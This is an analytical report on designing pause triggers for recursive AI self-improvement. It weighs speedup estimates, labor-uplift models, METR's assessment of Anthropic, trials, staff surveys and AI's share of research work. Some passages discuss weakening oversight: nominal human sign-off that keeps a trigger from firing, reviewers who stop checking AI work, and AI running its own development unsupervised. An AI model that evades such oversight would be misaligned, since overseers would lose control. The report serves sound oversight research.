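A trigger can use the level of AI capability as an early warning and the rate of improvement as a backstop, firing when either reaches its threshold. The discussion under *A breakdown of AI capability levels* includes a simple version, which would fire if AI doubled the labor that people would otherwise do or if overall progress became more than 1.5 times as fast. If each test had a 20% chance of missing a real onset and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But using both tests would also produce more false alarms. If each test gave a false alarm 10% of the time, also independently, at least one would do so 19% of the time. In practice the errors would probably overlap, so adding a second test would prevent fewer misses and cause fewer extra false alarms than these figures suggest.

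Anthropic and OpenAI already set thresholds for both what AI can do and how fast it is improving, but their capability thresholds are so high that AI may well reach the speed threshold first. That leaves both companies without an early warning that requires a halt. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding protections.

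Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI considered its goal of an "automated research intern" achieved, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company was aiming for an automated researcher, which would also set its own research questions, by March 2028. A trigger set at a capability level between the two could require a short pause for testing.

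A new ambiguity arises when the indicators disagree. A model might pass the research test while the measured pace of progress stays normal for six months, either because the test was too easy or because the measurements lag. Forethought's shorter window could help. Once a model passed the research test, the backstop would trigger after six months of fast progress instead of 18.

### Acting on a forecast

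Anthropic's rate threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. This can remove the whole delay, because a developer that expects the acceleration does not have to wait for it to show up in an average. Anthropic used this option in November 2026, when it based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

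But "expect" is too vague without a date and a probability. Someone who thinks a doubling is 60% likely within five years could be said to expect it, while someone who thinks it is 30% likely within six months could not, even though the second person has more reason to act now. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing did not specify which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders who can repeat a measurement still cannot check a forecast they have not seen.

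A better rule would set a time horizon and a probability threshold. For example, the trigger could fire when a developer puts the chance of a doubling within six months at one in three or more. A threshold below one half makes sense if pausing too late is worse than pausing too early. The developer could publish its forecasts after a delay so that others could check whether they had been consistently too low.

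Forethought suggests tying forecasts to particular training runs. A company might predict that a run of 10^28 operations would make software progress three times as fast, and that a run ten times larger would make it five times as fast. The company could then use the forecast to decide whether to start a specific run, though the forecast would depend on the same uncertain link between ability and speed that is a problem for level-based triggers.

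### Acting on a change in the rate

A trigger could also depend on whether progress is still speeding up. Anthropic's threshold includes this condition, so it excludes AI speedups that other factors cancel out. The company added this exclusion in July 2026, reasoning that those factors might continue. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

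Requiring progress to be accelerating separates a single jump in speed from a process that feeds itself. Used alone, this condition could trigger a pause at a low speed, before the pace of progress had doubled. But a change in speed is harder to measure than speed. Suppose a developer knows the pace in each half-year to within 30%. If the errors are independent, it knows the ratio between two consecutive half-years only to within about 42%. A pace that doubles every year rises by 41% in six months, so the developer could not reliably tell that acceleration from a constant pace.

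The condition also exempts rapid but steady progress. A developer whose models improved at ten times the normal pace, with no sign of further acceleration, would not meet it, despite the dangers Ord describes. A rising rate is a good reason to pause earlier, for example at 1.5x instead of 2x, but a developer already moving that fast should not be exempt just because its rate is steady.

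## How can a speedup in AI progress be measured?

A company could truthfully report on the same day that AI had made its researchers four times as productive (labor uplift), doubled the pace at which its algorithms improve (the speedup of algorithmic progress) and raised its overall pace of progress to one and a half times that of a baseline period (the speedup multiplier). A trigger set at "2x" would have fired on the first two figures but not on the third.

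### From overall progress to algorithms

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms normally each triple in a year, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling the pace of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold. That is three triplings instead of one, so algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

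The same reasoning works for other mixes of the two ingredients:

algorithmic speedup = 1 + (overall speedup − 1) / s

Here s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, which is one half in Anthropic's example. Algorithmic progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast if that share were two thirds, and four times as fast if it were one third. Cotra estimates the required speedup at about 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

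The formula assumes that computing power keeps growing at its normal rate. If it grew ninefold in a year instead of threefold, algorithms would need to improve only ninefold, twice their normal pace, to bring the combined gain to 81. The formula also treats computing power and algorithms as separate, but some new algorithms may work only in larger models. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that algorithmic progress might be much slower if companies could not keep scaling up training.

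### From algorithms to labor

To estimate how much more labor a given speedup in algorithms needs, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, the simplest standard model in economics for output that depends on more than one input. It raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If labor and experiment compute matter equally,

research output = labor^0.5 × compute^0.5

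Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling only one raises it by about 41%. If experiment compute stays the same, labor has to grow fourfold to double the output and ninefold to triple it. This is how Cotra converts a twofold to threefold speedup in algorithms into a fourfold to ninefold labor uplift.

The equal weights are a guess. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites an estimate of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, which means that doubling research output takes about 3.5 times the labor. Kwa concludes that Anthropic would reach its 2x threshold at about that increase in labor. But Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, and in its example algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. With Kwa's weights, that would take 7.4 times the labor, so treating a doubling of research output as a doubling of overall progress roughly halves the estimate.

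A Cobb-Douglas model also assumes that enough labor can always make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula in which this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. Cobb-Douglas is the middle case, where σ equals 1. Above 1, labor replaces compute more easily. Below 1, each input needs the other, and extra researchers eventually have nothing to run their experiments on. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, the formula gives these labor requirements:

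| σ | Labor for 2x algorithmic progress | Labor for 3x algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 5.4x | 26x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4x | 9x |
| 1.5 | 3.5x | 6.7x |

At σ = 0.5, output approaches but never reaches twice its old level as labor grows. The choice of model therefore matters more than the exact weights, and researchers disagree about which model to use. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One of them said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. But labor was the constraint for an Anthropic researcher who, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

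Davidson thinks the recent speedup rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck, since the pace of progress has roughly doubled without hitting one. That seems right if AI labor caused most of the doubling. The speedup would then exclude the top row of the table but not the second, and Davidson still thinks computing power could plausibly become a bottleneck a little later.

### Why the uplift has to keep growing

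An uplift that initially doubles the pace of progress will not sustain that pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and extra computing power compensated for this at the normal pace, but AI has to make up the difference at the higher one. Cotra therefore gives a higher figure of roughly ten, but calls it very uncertain.

The longer a speedup lasts, the more labor it takes to sustain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year, the pace of research is proportional to research effort, and *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles, is 1.2. After six months at double speed, algorithms are 1.7 times better than they would otherwise have been. Maintaining that speed then takes 1.6 times as much research effort, or 2.5 times as much labor in the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas model, so the original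 fourfold uplift in labor has to become tenfold.

After a full year, the required uplift is about 25-fold. If algorithmic progress were three times as fast instead of twice, the required uplift would exceed 50-fold after six months. Cotra's figure of ten therefore fits a fairly modest algorithmic speedup that AI has sustained for only about half a year.

The uplift could also be lower than ten. Davidson points out that some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Researchers can go faster without much more labor while a new method offers easy gains.

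Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, because ten people working in parallel rarely produce ten times as much valuable work. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved such a speedup by hiring any number of people.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure a company's overall speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny, the work ran for 11 weeks, ending on October 29, and required the equivalent of two to three full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models.

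Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR said Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before that, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

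The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated 1.9x by fitting one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it. Brinsa explains that the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices gave the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

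Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggested that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make 1.9x an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another question is whether Anthropic's progress sped up or only jumped once. A single unusually large model could raise the average for a year without changing the underlying pace. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model could explain the public models but does not fit once the internal ones are included. With more recent internal models, the estimate rose from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

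A forum user refitted METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards. In this fit, which excludes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, progress after the jump is 1.63 times as fast as before (dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*). The analysis is casual and uses only a few data points, but it shows that a real acceleration can be smaller than the headline figure. A developer should decide how to treat a jump before it sees the data, because that choice could determine whether a 2x trigger fires.

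Any error in the overall speedup grows on the way to labor uplift. With half of normal progress coming from algorithms and equal weights for labor and compute, METR's figures correspond to very different amounts of extra research work:

| Overall speedup | Algorithmic speedup | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.9x | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

The table's figures are based on the assumptions that AI labor caused the whole speedup and that ideas do not get harder to find. Even with these simplifications, the labor uplift varies almost tenfold across a range of overall speedups that METR would not find surprising.

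Anthropic may have much better evidence on the middle column. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore have to use a simple model to infer what Anthropic and METR could examine more directly. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free AI use. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this gives much reason to doubt the estimate, but a trigger that relied on one invited evaluator would depend on that evaluator's relationship with the company lasting.

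The index also has limits. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the tasks and newer models have little room to score higher. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Saturation can hide an acceleration, but progress on tasks with clear answers may overstate progress on open-ended work, where someone first has to decide what is worth doing.

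### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure labor uplift without relying on people's own estimates. METR had experienced open-source programmers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and compared the times. In early 2025, tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had thought AI was making them about 20% faster.

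METR (2026) reported on a second trial in February, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced working time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the newly recruited developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

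Some people refused to take part in the trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

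Paying participants more, shortening the trials, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks could reduce these problems. Assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole trial would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more people might then refuse to take part. AI companies could run such trials on their own research staff. But the more AI helps, the more a company loses by making people work without it, so the trials become more expensive just when their results are needed to tell whether a trigger point has been reached.

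Even a perfect trial of this kind measures only how quickly people finish particular tasks. A company would still need a model like Cotra's to estimate from the result how much overall progress has sped up.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI had tripled their speed. For questions about the value of their work, the median answer was a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. The gap could arise if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project might not gain much from it.

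Value is closer to what a trigger needs to measure, but people find it harder to estimate. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

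Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a staff survey to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. METR objected to the survey partly because its questions were coarse. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought it almost impossible would have given the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45%.

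METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticizes how Anthropic collected the answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that their responses were a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic followed up only with them. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. Rechecking only the answers that imply higher risk can lower the overall estimate even if everyone involved is honest.

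METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied substantially on other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either adding an answer option for a chance below 1% or letting respondents enter their own percentage.

Later self-reports were much higher. In March 2026, the median Anthropic respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic should explain what it thinks the true effect is and why, and that, preferably, a third party should interview employees, managers and company leaders. By October, staff voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

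Cotra notes that 12 is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate from the economic model. This agreement should carry little weight, because the polls measured how much faster people felt they worked, while the model estimates how much more useful research they produce. If gains in speed overstate gains in value as much as they did in METR's survey, a reported twelvefold gain in speed would mean roughly a six- to eightfold gain in value.

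Kwa's July estimate is based on output rather than opinion. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, after allowing for some of the extra code being of little use. This probably understates the total uplift because it assumes that AI doesn't help with other research work.

### Counting public discoveries

Outsiders could also look for a speedup in results that anyone can check. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses many public records to compare discoveries before and after January 2026. The clearest rise is in software security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. For the data-transfer tool cURL, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. Mathematics also seemed to speed up, though METR found that harder to measure.

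METR examined seven records with long histories in algorithms, the field most relevant to a pause trigger, and found no clear acceleration. One of them, the nanoGPT speedrun, is a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on the same hardware, which makes it close to a direct public measure of algorithmic progress. AI had contributed five improvements to the speedrun, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain. The chess program Stockfish continued to gain about 50 rating points a year.

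These records could miss a speedup inside AI companies, which have good reason to keep better training methods secret. The difference between fields may also reflect how much people spend on AI in each. A speedup in public algorithmic progress would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed, but we could infer little about any one company from its absence.

### Faster than when?

Every speedup multiplier depends on its baseline. METR's baseline included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger. If, for example, the baseline was a fifth below the company's usual pace, a rate 1.9 times the baseline would be only about 1.5 times the usual pace. Anthropic's threshold partly guards against this by also requiring twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

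A baseline can also be too fast. AI was already helping with research in 2025, so part of METR's baseline already includes some of the speedup METR was trying to measure. If AI had raised the average pace of progress in the baseline by 10%, progress would now be 2.1 times as fast as without AI, not 1.9. Plausible corrections in either direction can therefore move the estimate across a 2x threshold or well away from it.

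With an earlier baseline, AI would have contributed less to the progress being measured, but the comparison would be between very different ways of building models. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline covers months before and after these models appeared. A baseline that ended before they appeared would probably have shown slower progress, which would have made the multiplier higher.

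A moving baseline would be the worst choice. If a company always compared this year's rate of progress with last year's, a permanent tenfold speedup would measure as 10x in the first year and 1x every year after. A trigger needs fixed dates, a named set of models and a rule for revising old scores, all chosen before the measurement.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed substantially in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR's figure is a subjective judgment, and some of the evidence behind it is secret.

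Taken literally, 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7x. At that share, a trigger that required AI alone to double the pace would not be met until the total reached 2.25x. Anthropic asks only whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This lower standard is more practical, and it helps explain why Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

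There may be no single correct percentage of a speedup to attribute to AI. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast and extra hiring alone 1.2 times as fast. If the effects multiply, the two together make it 1.8 times as fast. Of the extra 0.8, AI would account for 0.5 by itself and hiring for 0.2, but the remaining 0.1 exists only because the new staff also use AI. Analysts could reasonably attribute 63% or 75% of the speedup to AI, depending on whether they count that 0.1 under hiring or AI.

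A trigger that counts only AI's contribution could also allow a lot of acceleration before it fires. In Kwa's example, a company's computing power grows eightfold over two years while AI raises labor uplift to about 3.5. With weights of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on computing power, research input would be about five times as high as at the start, but AI's contribution would have only just reached 2x. Progress might not be five times as fast, because some of the extra input would go into finding harder ideas.

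The cause of a speedup matters because it affects what comes next. A speedup from a burst of hiring will probably level off, whereas better AI can go on to speed up its own development. Outsiders usually lack the developer's data on its hiring, computing power and methods, so when the overall pace of progress has doubled and the cause is in dispute, the developer should have to show that AI was not responsible.

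## Could AI's share of research work be the trigger?

Analysts estimating a speedup have to choose a baseline and a scale of progress, then argue about causes. AI's share of research work looks much simpler because it is a single percentage that needs no baseline year and rises toward an obvious end point at 100%. Most people would understand a promise to pause once AI did 90% of a company's research.

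The promise would mean little until the company explained how it counted the work. Suppose a project has ten tasks. AI does eight of them, which would have taken a researcher two hours each, and writes 9,000 of the project's 10,000 lines of code. The researcher spends 24 hours on the other two tasks, choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. Running the AI costs $200, and the researcher's time costs $2,400.

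AI has then done 90% of the work by lines of code, 80% by tasks, 40% by the hours a person would have needed, 8% by spending and none of it by major decisions. All five are AI labor shares, but a trigger set at 75% would fire on only the first two. The spending share can also fall while AI does the same work. If the price of AI halved, that share would drop to 4%.

### What the companies have reported

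AI's share of work is easiest to measure for code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code, and the remainder includes automatically generated files that no person wrote.

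The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines doesn't measure their quality. Together, the two figures still don't show whether AI replaced human coding or added to it. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, the other 20% was still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. If Claude wrote 95%, the other 5% was only 0.4 times the 2024 amount, so AI had replaced more than half of what people used to write.

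AI can write most of the code without greatly speeding up the work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in its August risk report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, but the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

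Anthropic has since started to measure how much of its research and development AI leads. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They describe AI-led work as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Scribner (2026) adds in *What "RSI" means* that AI collaborates on 90% of the work. Within a few months, the company could have reported its AI labor share as 26%, 80% or 90%.

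OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every workday of human labor. That makes AI's share about 76% of all hours worked, up from less than half before June. But an hour of running time can represent much more or much less work than an hour of human labor. An agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend all night on an approach that fails.

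AI's share of the decisions at OpenAI seems to be much smaller. Scribner cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments and correcting much of their work. But people direct those experiments. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

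### Most of the speedup comes in the last few percent

A share counted in human hours has a simple link to research output. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *a* of the work instantly and people put all their time into the rest, labor output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

If AI does 80% of research work, people can get through up to five times as much research as before, and at 95%, up to twenty times as much. These limits assume that AI does its share instantly. If it did its 95% ten times as fast as people, output would rise only about sevenfold.

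The simple model from the preceding section, with half of normal progress coming from algorithms and square-root returns to labor, turns these gains into overall speedups:

| Share of work AI does | Labor output | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.2x |
| 80% | 5x | 1.6x |
| 90% | 10x | 2.1x |
| 95% | 20x | 2.7x |
| 99% | 100x | 5.5x |

Raising AI's share of research work from zero to 80% increases the pace of progress from 1x to 1.6x, while raising it from 95% to 99% doubles the pace from 2.7x to 5.5x. Anthropic's twofold threshold corresponds to a share of about 89%, and OpenAI's fivefold threshold to almost 99%. A company that measured its share as 95%, give or take three points, would know only that progress was between 2.3 and 4 times as fast as normal.

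Verbal descriptions are even less precise. Anthropic considers a future in which people spend most of their time setting direction, a "single-digit fraction" of the work. Overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast as normal if that fraction were 9%, and 5.5 times as fast if it were 1%.

The exact figures depend on the model. Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double if people worked about five times as fast, so a company would reach 2x when AI's share of the work is 80%, not 89%. If a shortage of computing power limits research, the last few percent will matter much less.

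The table also applies only to AI's share of all research work, and coding is only part of that work. If coding took up 40% of researchers' time and AI did 80% of it instantly, AI would have taken over 32% of the work. Labor output would then be about 1.5 times its old level, not the five times you would get by putting Anthropic's 80% straight into the formula.

Anthropic's other two figures, 26% and 90%, imply very different speedups. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no other help, progress would speed up by about 8%. If it did 90% instantly, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. The 26% figure leaves out the help AI gives with work that people lead. The 90% figure gives a result close to METR's estimate partly by luck, since AI contributed to much of that work without doing all of it. A trigger set at AI leading half of the research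 would not have been reached, even though the pace had roughly doubled by METR's estimate.

A company could instead base the threshold on the share of work still done by people. Each time that share halves, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the potential labor output doubles, so the measure still registers large changes when AI does nearly all the work. For example, the trigger could be met when a fixed set of research projects takes a tenth of the human hours it would have taken in 2024. But this is equivalent to a tenfold labor uplift, so the company would still need a baseline year and the same difficult trials and surveys to measure it.

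### New work for AI and for people

AI also changes which work a company does. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was work they would not otherwise have done, such as fixing minor annoyances and building nice-to-have tools.

Counting this extra work inflates the share. Suppose AI does work that would have taken people 100 hours, and people work another 25 hours. AI's share is 80%, which suggests a fivefold gain. But if 27 of the 100 hours were extra work, the company would have done only 98 hours of work without AI. That work now takes people 25 hours, so the gain is 3.9-fold. For this reason, a commenter on a Redwood Research post calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure.

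People also take up new work. Suppose AI research in 2024 consisted of 100 equally large tasks and AI can now do them all, but people have taken up 25 new tasks of the same size, such as checking AI's results and choosing among its proposals. AI's share is then 100% of the 2024 tasks but only 80% of the current ones.

Toner and colleagues call a future in which this keeps happening the "expanding pie" model. In that future, a trigger set at 100% of current work would never fire, however fast progress became. A trigger based on the 2024 list would fire, though people might still be doing essential work. The 2024 list is therefore better for detecting a speedup, while a list of current work is better for judging how much of the process people still control.

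### Approval by a person who changes nothing

A company can also keep AI's share below 100% by having a person sign off on the results. If work counts as AI's only when no person took part, one approval click per project is enough to keep the trigger from firing. Anthropic's measure of AI-led work is less vulnerable because it allows for high-level supervision, but someone then has to decide what counts as high-level.

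Human approval can be a real safeguard. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. But a reviewer who has to approve 240 changes in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is probably too little time to do either.

Companies already face pressure to automate the work that people still do. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". If a pause were triggered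 only when AI did 100% of the research work, companies would have a reason to keep those people on in name only.

Data on what reviewers do would help distinguish real involvement from a formality. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so they were still contributing. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude fell steadily for a year. Fewer corrections could mean that the AI has improved or that its reviewers have stopped looking closely. A company could find out which by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

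### What to disclose instead

Researchers who study automation mostly want companies to publish several indicators. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14, because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. The indicators include how researchers divide their time, how much research spending goes to capital instead of staff, and how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. It could be a serious warning if AI took part in more of those decisions while people found more defects in its work. Companies could report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

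Toner and colleagues suggest counting the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. They would also compare how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people. This comparison could show how far the company's leaders trust AI's research judgment, and it is harder to inflate than a count of lines of code because the company has to commit scarce computing power. Hiring patterns, such as a company laying off junior engineers while recruiting research scientists, could also help, but they may change only after AI has taken over much of the work.

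In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues ask for a breakdown of research spending into people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Outsiders could use this breakdown to improve their estimates of *r*, which determines whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

Some disclosure has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and how computing power is allocated. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations verify such figures from inside the company. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

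*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss tracks results regardless of who did the research, but it doesn't include any gains from the reinforcement learning that follows.

Disclosure also has wider support than fixed limits. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favored transparency, but the group was split on whether regulators should draw red lines. But Toner and colleagues warn that strict reporting laws could make companies more guarded in their informal dealings with governments, so a badly designed requirement could reduce what officials learn.

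AI's share of the work could still determine when outsiders inspect a company more closely. For instance, once AI led half of a company's research, the company might have to give independent evaluators its data on human hours, spending and the pace of progress. The decision to pause would then depend on those data. Measuring AI's share imprecisely would do less harm, because crossing the threshold would only start an inspection.

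## How would one establish that an AI can do research on its own?

Figures on AI's share of the work describe what AI does while people direct it, so they don't show whether the research would continue if those people left. If it would, human attention would no longer limit how fast AI improves.

An AI could do research on its own in at least four senses. It could complete an experiment that someone has specified, choose which experiment to run, carry a project through months of dead ends, or replace a whole research team. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to develop roughly along this path, from tools that make people faster, to AI that handles parts of a project, to AI that runs complete research cycles.

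OpenAI's agents are partway through the first stage. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finish, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September also belongs to this stage, although some of its tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. A pledge to pause once AI can "do research autonomously" might therefore already apply, or might not apply for years.

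### Sending the researchers home

The most direct test of whether AI can replace a research staff would be to dismiss the staff and see whether the laboratory's research slowed down. Anthropic's replacement threshold is in effect a prediction of how that test would turn out.

No company is likely to run this substitution test. If the AI failed, the company would fall months behind its competitors and perhaps lose the researchers to them. If the AI succeeded, it would have been running its own development unsupervised, which is what a pause is supposed to prevent.

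The result would also be hard to interpret. At first the AI would be carrying out plans that people had made, so poor judgment about what to try next might not show for months. A small slowdown would be impossible to distinguish from noise. If people still added a tenth to the useful work that AI did by itself, sending them home would slow research by only about 5% in the equal-weight model used earlier for labor uplift. Even with a year of data, METR could only place Anthropic's speedup between about 1.3x and 3x. A laboratory could also pass the test with AI that couldn't do its researchers' jobs, if those researchers had spent most of their time waiting for computing power.

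A smaller version is feasible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and compared the results with what it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. An AI company could try the same with one research team for a month, with people still reviewing the work before it affected a new model. The company would have to set a budget first, since some researchers already run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen.

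### How research benchmarks wear out

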